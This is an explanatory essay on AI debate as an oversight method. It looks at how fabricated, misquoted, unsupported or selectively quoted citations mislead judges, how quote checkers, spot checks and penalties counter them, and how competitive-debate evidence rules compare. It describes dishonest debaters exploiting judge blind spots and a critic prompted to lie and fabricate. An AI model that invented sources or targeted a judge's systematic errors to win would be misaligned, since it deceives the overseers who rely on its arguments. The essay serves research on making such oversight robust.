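# How statistics and sources the judge cannot verify affect AI debate as an oversight method

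## Debate as oversight and the claims a judge cannot check

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. The debaters support their answers with statistics, quotations and references to papers, but the judge often has no practical way to check these before deciding. An item the judge cannot check is an unverifiable citation. If judges give unverifiable citations more credit than they deserve, a debater can use them to win with a wrong answer.

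Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully assess. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, illustrates a similar problem between people with a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has the same weakness because human ratings supply the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful.

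In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI agents debate a question before a judge. Both agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Because only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but Alice had a motive to bring it up.

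A result from complexity theory makes this idea more precise. If the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), H alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent may give H supporting evidence x to check, H can answer questions of the form "there is an x that H accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply, the form becomes "there is an x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes". With polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. It assumes that H can correctly evaluate the final claim, but the holiday debate ends on a fact about the passport office that the judge may be unable to check.

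The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which one debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the other cannot efficiently refute. Those arguments are long and tangled, but an invented statistic can do similar damage in one sentence.

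Recent evidence also supports debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But the judge could see each mathematical solution in full, which isn't the case when a debater cites a survey.

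### The protocols and how researchers score them

To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need a version of debate without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single AI system (or a human expert standing in for one) argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, but consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Forcing the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy for debate to outperform, so Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*,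 drop that requirement to make the comparison cleaner.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. For consultancy, it is the average of accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

The naive baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the candidate answers. Without it, a judge's accuracy after a debate doesn't show how much the debate helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which serves the same purpose. In one of their settings, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Their human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a much lower final score but a gain about three times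 as large.

Most of these experiments also have to simulate a judge who is outmatched by the debaters. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything one could debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge, rather than ones who think better. In this setup, called information asymmetry, the debaters can read material that the judge cannot.

### QuALITY, the standard test bed

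The text hidden from the judge is usually a short story. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to compose multiple-choice questions on texts that average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words). One group answered the questions after reading the whole text with no time limit. Another had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 of 6,737 questions that the careful readers could answer but most of the hurried readers got wrong. New readers with unlimited time scored 89.1% on HARD questions.

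Michael and colleagues based their debates on HARD questions about old science fiction stories, keeping two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short excerpts they chose to reveal, which averaged 3.5% of the story in debates between people. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

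Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar set-up with AI debaters and a quote checker, a program that searches the story for an exact match to each marked quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified ones. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in these debates, against a naive baseline of 60%. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the checker, because without it the debater on the wrong side could make up an alternative story and the judge could not detect it. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, makes the same point as a design rule, that evidence "should be checkable by the judge."

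QuALITY is an easy case for checking claims because all the evidence is in one short text and the checker has a copy. A debate about a drug or a tax would draw on thousands of documents, some of them behind paywalls, and on information a model learned in training and cannot trace to any source.

### Four ways a citation can mislead

In an invented debate, the question is whether brighter street lights on some of a town's roads reduced burglary. The debaters have the council's evaluation report, but the judge does not. It reads: "Burglaries on the relit streets fell by 12% in the year after installation. On similar streets with the old lamps they fell by 13%." A later page adds: "Residents of the relit streets said they felt safer after dark." Debater A has to argue that the lights reduced burglary, and debater B has to argue that they made no difference, which is the right answer on this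 evidence.

A can mislead the judge by citing a source or quotation that does not exist (a fabricated citation) or by changing the words of a real passage (a misquotation). A can also cite a real source that does not support the claim (an unsupported citation), or quote a source accurately but mislead by leaving something out (a selective quotation).

| Kind | What A writes | What is wrong | Exact-match check |
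|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The report concludes: "The lights prevented some 200 burglaries." | The report has no such sentence | Catches it |
| Misquoted | "Burglaries on the relit streets fell by 21% in the year after installation." | The figure is 12% | Catches it |
| Unsupported | The report found that the lights deter burglars: "Residents of the relit streets said they felt safer after dark." | The sentence is real but concerns feelings, not burglaries | Passes it |
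| Selectively quoted | "Burglaries on the relit streets fell by 12% in the year after installation." | The next sentence shows the same fall without new lights | Passes it |

Even these two checks can miss false claims. If A mentions a county police survey that never took place but doesn't put anything in quotation marks, the program has nothing to compare. Khan and colleagues' checker examines only text inside quotation tags. A checker that strips all punctuation would also accept "1.2%" as a match for "12%", because it would remove the decimal point.

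The two passes may be worse than no check at all, because they put the label "verified" beside a misleading claim. The label means only that the words appear in the report, but a judge could easily take it to mean that A's conclusion is correct.

If debater A quotes a source selectively, debater B can quote the next sentence and have it verified too. A consultancy has no opposing debater to do this. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran with human experts, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved key evidence that the judge failed to get from a dishonest consultant.

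An opponent does not entirely prevent a debater from misleading the judge through selective evidence. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge program. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could fake a pixel, so the dishonest program could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. It still won on about 11% of the images when it had to name its false digit in advance, and on about 26% when it did not. Similarly, Barnes and colleagues found that in debates between people about physics, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. Selection can also do harm when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model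 that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information about a matter the judge never set out to assess.

### Uncheckable in principle and uncheckable in practice

Some claims are impossible for anyone to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result nobody ever reveals, where debating whether the coin landed heads is not useful. If A reports that a retired burglar once said in private that bright lights put him off, and no record exists, nobody can check that claim either.

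The council's report, by contrast, exists, but the judge doesn't check it because they lack the time, access or skill. Time can be very short, since Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges who could read a debate and decide within ten minutes. In debates using QuALITY, the judge has no access to the source text. Even a judge who has the report may lack the skill to check it. Someone who has never heard of a comparison group may read the sentence about the old lamps and not see how it bears on the question.

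The two cases differ because somebody else could check the report, and that possibility restrains a debater even when nobody checks. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she told the truth. Michael and colleagues likewise suggest that human debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants because a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

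This fails if the opponent cannot show the judge that a claim is false. Inventing a citation like the police survey is easier than refuting it. B can say that the survey does not exist, but the judge cannot check that either, and B has to prove a negative about a source with a name and a date.

### What counts as over-rewarding

A judge need not ignore claims it cannot check. Debaters with the right answer may find real sources more easily, and if so, a citation is some evidence that the debater is right. A judge over-rewards citations when it gives them more weight than the actual link between citing a source and being right justifies.

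Suppose 60% of arguments for right answers cite a study, and 50% of arguments for wrong answers do. A citation is then 1.2 times as likely to appear in an argument for a right answer. An undecided judge who learns only that the argument for an answer cites a study should raise their confidence in that answer from 50% to about 55%. A judge who moves to 70% gives the citation too much weight. One possible cause is authority bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it carries references or expert labels, whatever its content. Debaters can also exploit systematic errors like this one to win instead of winning by being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

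To test whether judges over-reward citations, the experimenter has to hold the argument fixed and change only the citation, for instance by showing some judges A's case for the street lights with the police survey attached and others the same case without it. Counting how often well-referenced arguments win is not enough. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters use more verified quotations, and these debaters presumably argue better in other ways as well, so quotations would be associated with winning even if the judge skipped them. AI judges in Khan and colleagues' tests also favoured longer arguments, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the versions should match in length and be shown with the answers in both orders.

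Such an experiment measures how far a citation moves the judge. Whether that is too far depends on how often citations accompany right and wrong answers. If an experimenter attaches invented references equally often to both, the references give no evidence about which answer is right, so any shift towards the cited answer is excessive within the experiment. But the judge doesn't know this and may be applying a habit that works well enough where most references are genuine. To show that judges over-reward citations in real debates, a researcher would need to know how often citations accompany right and wrong answers in those debates. These rates could also change, because once debaters learn that references win debates, those defending wrong answers have every reason to supply them too.

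## What an uncheckable citation can tell a rational judge

The earlier estimate, that a citation should raise an undecided judge's confidence from 50% to about 55%, comes from Bayes' rule. The judge multiplies their prior odds on an answer by the ratio of how often debaters cite a source when defending right answers to how often they do so when defending wrong ones. If debaters with wrong answers cite more often, the ratio is below 1 and a citation counts against the side that makes it.

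### When only one side cites

Here, the honest side is the debater with the right answer, and the dishonest side is its opponent. In a hypothetical example, the honest side cites only real sources and has one on 60% of questions. The dishonest side never has a real source but fabricates one on 90% of questions, independently of whether the honest side has one. The judge starts undecided and cannot tell a real source from a fabricated one.

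Both sides cite on 54% of questions and neither does on 4%, and in those debates the citations don't help the judge. The honest side alone cites on 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of questions, and the dishonest side alone on 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. When exactly one side cites, a judge who backs that side is right one time in seven (0.06/0.42). If the judge does this and tosses a coin in the other debates, their overall accuracy is 35%, compared with the 50% they would get by ignoring citations.

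A judge who knew the rates would back the side without a citation and reach 65% accuracy. The judge should do this even when the side with the citation argues fairly convincingly. If the arguments alone had made the judge 70% confident in the only side that cites, the citation should lower that confidence to 28%. Under the milder rates of the earlier example, 60% and 50%, the only side to cite is right 60% of the time, so some trust in the citation is reasonable.

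The judge's 65% accuracy would not last, though, because once judges distrust citations, the dishonest side does better by fabricating less. It can match the honest side by citing on 60% of questions. Citations then appear equally often on both sides, and the judge's accuracy returns to 50%. The same holds for any other visible feature of a citation, such as a journal name or a precise percentage, as long as the dishonest side can imitate it freely.

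Depending on their training and instructions, real debaters may not imitate this well, or may decline to fabricate at all. For one set of tests, Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt that leaves a deliberately misaligned critic "free to lie, fabricate arguments, and use any rhetorical strategy." A judge who faces more honest models could give their citations some credit, but would first need an estimate of both rates, perhaps from auditors who look up a sample of the sources after the debates.

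### Costless talk and provable facts

Economists studied this problem decades before anyone proposed AI debate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The receiver cannot verify the message, and sending it does not itself change either party's payoff, so economists call it cheap talk. In equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth falls in. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

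The model's standard example shows how quickly messages lose information as the two parties' aims diverge. Suppose street lights may reduce burglary by anything from 0% to 100%, with every figure equally likely. The council wants an accurate estimate, while the engineer advising it wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the figure it wants. If the council believed exact figures, the engineer would add 10 points. The engineer can therefore credibly convey only whether the effect is above or below 30%. If the engineer wants the estimate to be 25 points too high or more, no message conveys anything.

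A debater defending the wrong answer always wants the judge to be wrong, so its preferences are the opposite of the judge's. Unlike the model, debate has a second sender, the honest debater, whose interests match the judge's. But the judge doesn't know which debater is honest, and when neither debater is penalized for what it says, the dishonest one can say whatever the honest one would say.

A judge can learn more if debaters can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods, on a scale from 1 to 5, or stay silent. Sellers of 5s will prove it, because buyers would otherwise group them with sellers of worse goods. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has a 4 at best, so sellers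 of 4s prove theirs too, and so on down to sellers of 1s, who have nothing to gain by speaking. A sufficiently sceptical buyer therefore learns the quality of every seller's goods.

This requires a buyer who knows what the seller could have proved. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties could replace that knowledge. They found that it does not in general, but can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party then has a reason to disclose what the other leaves out. Even an unsophisticated decision maker can then reach the right decision.

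In the street-light debate, this kind of competition works for the council's report because the quote checker lets B prove what A left out. A's police survey is still cheap talk, because the checker turns cheap talk into provable disclosure only for text in the documents it holds.

### A judge who can check one fact

A judge who has time to look up one source but not all of them falls between these extremes. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request whether or not it is justified. The right answer depends on two facts, and the listener can check only one.

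They proved that a simple rule is always among the best. The speaker reports both facts. If the reported facts don't justify the request, the listener rejects it. Otherwise the listener tosses a fair coin, with each side assigned one of three actions: check the first fact, check the second, or reject outright. Both sides may have the same action. After a check, the listener accepts only if the fact is as reported. The listener doesn't need to be bound to this rule, because given the speaker's best strategy, the listener has no reason to depart from it.

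Suppose a single AI system argues, as in a consultancy, that a drug deserves approval. To deserve it, the drug must work and be safe, and there is one study on each question. The consultant always claims both studies came out well, and the judge can read only one. If the four possible combinations of results are equally likely, three ways of choosing which study the judge reads compare as follows.

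| Works? | Safe? | Consultant picks the study | Coin toss picks it | Judge always reads the safety study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong half the time | Right |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Wrong half the time | Wrong |
| No | No | Right | Right | Right |
| Share of wrong verdicts | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

No rule can bring the chance of error below 1/4 here. When a consultant claims that the drug works and is safe, the judge either rejects a drug that deserves approval or accepts the claim after reading at most one study. In the second case, a consultant whose drug passes only that study could have made the same claim and won. Glazer and Rubinstein call the general form of this argument the L-principle, under which the chances of error in the three cases with at least one good study must add up to at least 1.

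Rejecting every drug would also be wrong a quarter of the time, so the check gains nothing in this example. It becomes useful when good drugs are more common. If half of all drugs both work and are safe, and the other three combinations are equally likely, rejecting everything is wrong half the time, while the coin toss is wrong one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time.

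Letting the speaker choose what to check is the worst policy in the table, but it can help when one strong fact makes up for a weak one. In another of their examples, a request is justified if two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker, checks the first number and accepts if it is at least 1/2 is wrong 1/4 of the time. A listener who lets the speaker choose which number to check, and accepts if it is at least 2/3, is wrong 1/6 of the time.

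Checking a fact at random can also reduce errors. Suppose a listener should accept a claim if at least two of three yes-or-no facts are true. A listener who asks the speaker to name two true facts and checks one of them at random is wrong in 3/16 of cases, compared with 4/16 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. An argument in which every citation supports a necessary step resembles the drug case, so the judge should choose which citation to look up. Choosing at random is safer than always checking the first, because the debater can put its genuine source there.

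### A spot check with a penalty

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can punish a lie only by rejecting the request, but a debate judge has other ways to punish one. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the result then doesn't answer the original question. A second invented example shows how much difference a penalty makes.

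When the honest side cites a source, the dishonest side wins 50% of debates if it fabricates a source and nobody notices, and 35% if it cites nothing. Let q be the chance that a check detects the fabrication, and suppose the dishonest side always loses when that happens. If it fabricates, it then wins 0.5 × (1 − q) of debates. When q is above 30%, this is less than the 35% it would win by citing nothing.

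Without the penalty, the judge only disregards a fabricated source, and the dishonest side falls back to the 35% it would have had anyway. Fabricating a source is then never worse for that side than citing nothing, however good the checker is.

The 30% is the chance of detection across the whole debate, so the number of sources the judge has to check depends on how reliably the checker recognises fabrications and how many the debater makes. If the debater fabricates one source, a checker that recognises only 60% of fabrications has to examine half of all sources. If the debater fabricates three and the checker always recognises a fabrication, checking each source with a probability of about 11% is enough, because the debater can lose the debate if any one of the three is caught.

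A checker can also reject real sources, perhaps because they are behind a paywall or appeared under another title. Suppose that against an opponent who does not cite, the honest side wins 65% of debates when it cites and 50% when it doesn't. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of real sources and each rejection loses the debate, the honest side wins 0.65 × (1 − f) of the debates in which it cites. At a 10% false alarm rate, it wins only 58.5%, which removes almost half of the 15-point gain from citing. Once f exceeds about 23%, it wins less than 50% and stops citing.

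Penalties have other drawbacks. If a debater with the right answer adds an invented survey, that debater loses and the verdict on the question is wrong. A penalty for fabrication also does not deter selective quotation, and makes it more attractive by comparison. The example takes the win rates as fixed, but a judge who knows that some sources have passed a check may trust the rest more than before. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a report on debates with a restricted checker, gives some experimental reason for caution here.

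### What debate theory assumes about the judge

Much of the formal work on debate is about how few checks a judge needs, and assumes that each check gives the right result. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debate and the input together, to decide a question correctly.

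Their main technique, cross-examination, works on any computation that consists of simple logical steps called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her computation or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that step. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates.

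Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, they show that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. The judge can therefore settle a very long debate with a few checks, but cannot avoid checking entirely.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads every bit correctly. In a debate about a drug trial, Bob's pointer might be "page 14 of the trial report", which helps only if the judge can open that page. With so few checks, each one also matters more. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits, the chance of at least one misreading would be about 21%.

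Other protocols require less of the debaters. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* no longer requires Bob to know which of Alice's answers to subproblems are wrong. He only has to pick subproblems that strongly affect the outcome. The protocol treats human judgment as a black box that it can query. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

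*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post on how to train debaters, assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. This assumption holds for the invented police survey, since the explanation is that no such survey exists, but the judge can't check that explanation.

### When the judge makes systematic errors

Theorists at the UK government's AI Security Institute treat judge error as an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what one would have to show to rely on debate in training, lists "good human input" among the requirements. A follow-up post from the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. It lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions.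 If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which questions, up to that fraction, the judge gets wrong.

According to the post, a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make the protocol safe, because debaters may concentrate on the small share of questions where the judge is unreliable. Suppose a judge errs on only 1% of the factual questions people ordinarily ask, and nearly all of those errors involve invented sources. A trained debater who benefits from inventing sources could put one in every debate.

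A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter. One suggestion in reply was to have larger expert teams spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress and then lower it slightly, which makes the safety margin about as large as the protocol can tolerate.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the institute, presents an analysis in which debaters steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but combining votes can make matters worse if the jurors share a bias. For example, three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. If an invented survey misleads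 each of them 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested the jury proposal, which they attribute to a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Among human judges, the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably improve results. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of copies of one model. The mixed panels also gave their judges different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness of AI juries to correlated errors. With one small model, accuracy was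 46.3% for a single vote and 48.2% for five.

Training makes judge error more serious. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training on the judge's signal has converged. By then, the debaters have also had the most practice at finding the judge's mistakes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes this as finding a "bug" in the human judge, and leaves open how gradually debate fails as the judge becomes less ideal.

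### Where real judges break the assumptions

Real judges respond to features that carry no information. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters were told not to invent facts. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include more jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to exploit first impressions. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the rewriting gave no evidence about who was guilty. It still moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

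Of the four techniques, jargon is probably the closest to an impressive citation. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of jargon is probably smaller. A debater trained to win would similarly select techniques that sway the judge.

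Judges also stop too soon, and honest debaters do not argue perfectly. Among the mistakes Michael and colleagues identified in their debates between people, 29% involved a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's false intuition, 25% involved a judge ending the debate after a single round, and 46% involved an honest debater who could have made better use of the story. The theory guarantees the right verdict only when the honest side plays its best strategy, so stronger debaters could avoid some of these mistakes, although the dishonest side would improve as well.

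A judge who checks a citation can still be misled. In experiments reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people judging an AI system's answers became more confident in them after doing research online, including in the incorrect ones. Looking up whether a named survey exists is a narrower task than assessing a whole answer, and people may do it better. But a judge who searches for the survey and finds articles on the same subject could easily take them as confirmation.

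## How competitive debate treats evidence the judge cannot check

Competitive debaters also argue before judges who have little time to look anything up, and their organisations have written detailed rules about evidence. In American policy debate, debaters quote sources constantly and must be able to produce them. British Parliamentary debaters rely far less on sources, and under the rules, judges should give an argument little credit just for citing an authority.

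Tournament judges have a different job from judges in an AI debate. Policy teams argue both sides of a topic during a tournament, and the judge rewards the better debating, so a team can deserve to win while defending the wrong answer. There is also no answer key, so tournament results can't show how accurate judges are. But tournaments do have rules, tested in practice, for questions such as who has to prove that a source exists and what happens to a debater who invented one.

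### What policy debaters must be able to produce

In policy debate, two teams of two students argue for and against a proposed policy. Each team speaks for 26 minutes in total and spends much of that time reading quoted excerpts, called cards, aloud. Before each card, the speaker gives a short summary, called a tag, of what it shows.

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets the evidence rules for this and three other formats in American schools. The association, which serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, first offered evidence rules as an optional pilot in 2013. In 2016 it adopted a casebook that applies the rules to disputed situations.

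The rules define evidence as facts, statistics or examples that a debater can attribute to a specific, identifiable and authoritative source. Anything else counts as the debater's opinion. By this standard, much of what an AI model learned in training would not count as evidence, because the model cannot trace it to a source.

A debater reading a card has to give only the author's surname and the year, so a judge may hear "Garcia, 2024" without learning whether Garcia is a criminologist or a newspaper columnist. If the judge or an opponent asks, the debater must supply a full written citation, including the title, the page number and the author's qualifications where the source gives them.

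Debaters must also show the original source if their opponents ask during the debate or the judge asks at the end. For a book, this means the page they quoted and the pages before and after it. The rules ban ellipses inside a quotation unless the original has them. A speaker may skip words when reading aloud, but the written copy must include them and mark the parts read aloud. In the street-light debate, if A quoted the 12% fall in burglaries, these rules would let B ask for the page and find the 13% fall on streets with the old lamps.

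A debater who paraphrases must meet the same standard of accuracy and mark the passage in the source. Private correspondence is inadmissible because other teams cannot obtain it and its authenticity is hard to verify. The retired burglar's private remark in the earlier example would therefore not count, even if he made it.

However, the definition of an original source includes published debate handbooks, files from debate institutes and a shared online collection, so a debater who copies a faulty quotation from a handbook can answer a request for the original by showing the handbook. Under the casebook, debaters can also provide the full text of the evidence with a citation that someone could use to find the original, so an invented passage with a plausible citation could pass until somebody searched for the source. Debaters remain responsible for the accuracy of what they read, wherever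 they got it, but an opponent may need the real article to prove that a copy is wrong.

### Distorted, non-existent and clipped evidence

Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, for instance by removing "not". Adding words without putting them in brackets also counts as distortion.

Non-existent evidence includes fabricated citations, sources that don't contain the quoted passage, paraphrases with no source to check them against, and sources that the debater cannot or will not produce on request. The debater who cites a source therefore has to prove that it exists. In the street-light debate, B would only have to ask for A's police survey, and A would break the rules if A couldn't provide it.

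A debater who cites a real source but can't find it during the debate also loses. If the debater produces the source within 20 minutes after the debate, officials may waive the disqualification that would otherwise follow, but the loss stands. This makes citing a real source riskier for an honest debater, as the false alarms did in the previous section's example.

Clipping means claiming to have read all the highlighted text of a card while skipping parts of it. If nobody notices, the team gets credit for words it never read aloud. The rules also forbid straw arguments, in which a debater attributes to an author a view that the author describes only to reject, even if every quotation is accurate.

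The table applies these rules to things debater A might do in the street-light debate.

| What A does | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a police survey and cannot produce it | Non-existent evidence | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
| Changes "12%" to "21%" in a quotation | Distortion or non-existent evidence | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
| Claims to have read a whole highlighted passage but skips half | Clipping | Loss and zero speaker points |
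| Presents a view that the report rejects as its conclusion | Straw argument | Loss and zero speaker points |
| Leaves out the author's name | Incomplete oral citation | Up to the judge, who may do nothing |
| Says the lights deter burglars, then reads that residents "felt safer after dark" | None that clearly applies | None, unless B persuades the judge |
| Reads the sentence about the 12% fall and stops | None | None, unless B persuades the judge |

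The heaviest penalties therefore fall mostly on the same tricks that an exact-match quote checker would catch. It is largely left to the opponent to challenge unsupported citations and selective quotations. A strict judge might treat the claim about deterring burglars as an inaccurate paraphrase, but the casebook doesn't address this. The rules also let B see the surrounding text and use it in a speech.

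Penalties can also extend beyond the tournament. In serious cases, the National Speech & Debate Association may inform the student's school, remove points the student has earned or revoke their membership. Because students risk much more than losing one debate, these penalties should deter fabrication even if the chance of detection is lower than the previous section's calculation requires. An AI debater has no later rounds or school record to lose, so its developers would have to build any penalty beyond losing the debate into its training.

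### Who has to object

A debater can formally accuse an opponent of distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping during a debate. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence from both teams. The accused team loses if the accusation is correct, and otherwise the accusing team loses. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Evidence Violation Protest Form* is therefore meant for debaters who are "certain" that they should protest. If there are several judges, they decide without conferring, and the majority prevails.

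A team that accuses its opponents of misusing evidence needs proof. In one casebook scenario, a team claims that its opponents removed the word "not" from a quotation, but the accusation fails because the team has no copy of the original. The team should have asked to see the source first. Asking has no downside, and the opponents would have committed a violation by refusing.

A rule that a team loses the debate if its accusation fails discourages frivolous accusations, but it also discourages some correct ones, especially from teams with strong arguments. Suppose the judge always rules correctly on accusations and the ruling decides the debate. A team that is 70% sure its opponents invented a source then has a 70% chance of winning if it accuses them. Accusing improves the chances of a team that would otherwise win half the time, but reduces those of a team that would otherwise win 80% of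 the time.

A coach can also wait until after the debate to allege distortion or non-existent evidence, provided the coach notifies officials within 20 minutes. If the officials see merit in the complaint, the accused team has 20 minutes to respond with evidence. A team that has already lost risks little in that debate by complaining. The rule also lets opponents challenge a source invented in the final speech, when they have no turn left to answer it.

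Debaters who think a source is weak, perhaps because its author is biased or its sample is small, can say so in their speeches. The judge treats this like any other argument, and the debate continues. The formal procedure instead deals with whether debaters have represented the source honestly.

Opponents can check only some of what they hear. Tracing 20 cards at two minutes each would take 40 minutes. The other team has eight minutes of preparation time, although one partner can search while someone else is speaking. Debaters may use the internet at the association's national tournament, but each district decides whether to allow it at its qualifying tournament.

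In college policy debate, the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026) say that participants should follow the American Forensics Association's code of ethics. The tournament's *Clipping* document would allow a judge who believes that a debater deliberately misrepresented what they had read to pursue the matter even if the opponents did not object. It also counts unclear reading as clipping if a recording does not show that the speaker read several sentences of the evidence clearly.

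It is sensible to let the judge act alone here, because a judge with the text in hand can compare it with what the speaker read aloud, while opponents who are busy preparing a reply may miss words the speaker skipped. It is harder for the judge to tell whether the text itself is genuine, and hearing the speech does not help with that.

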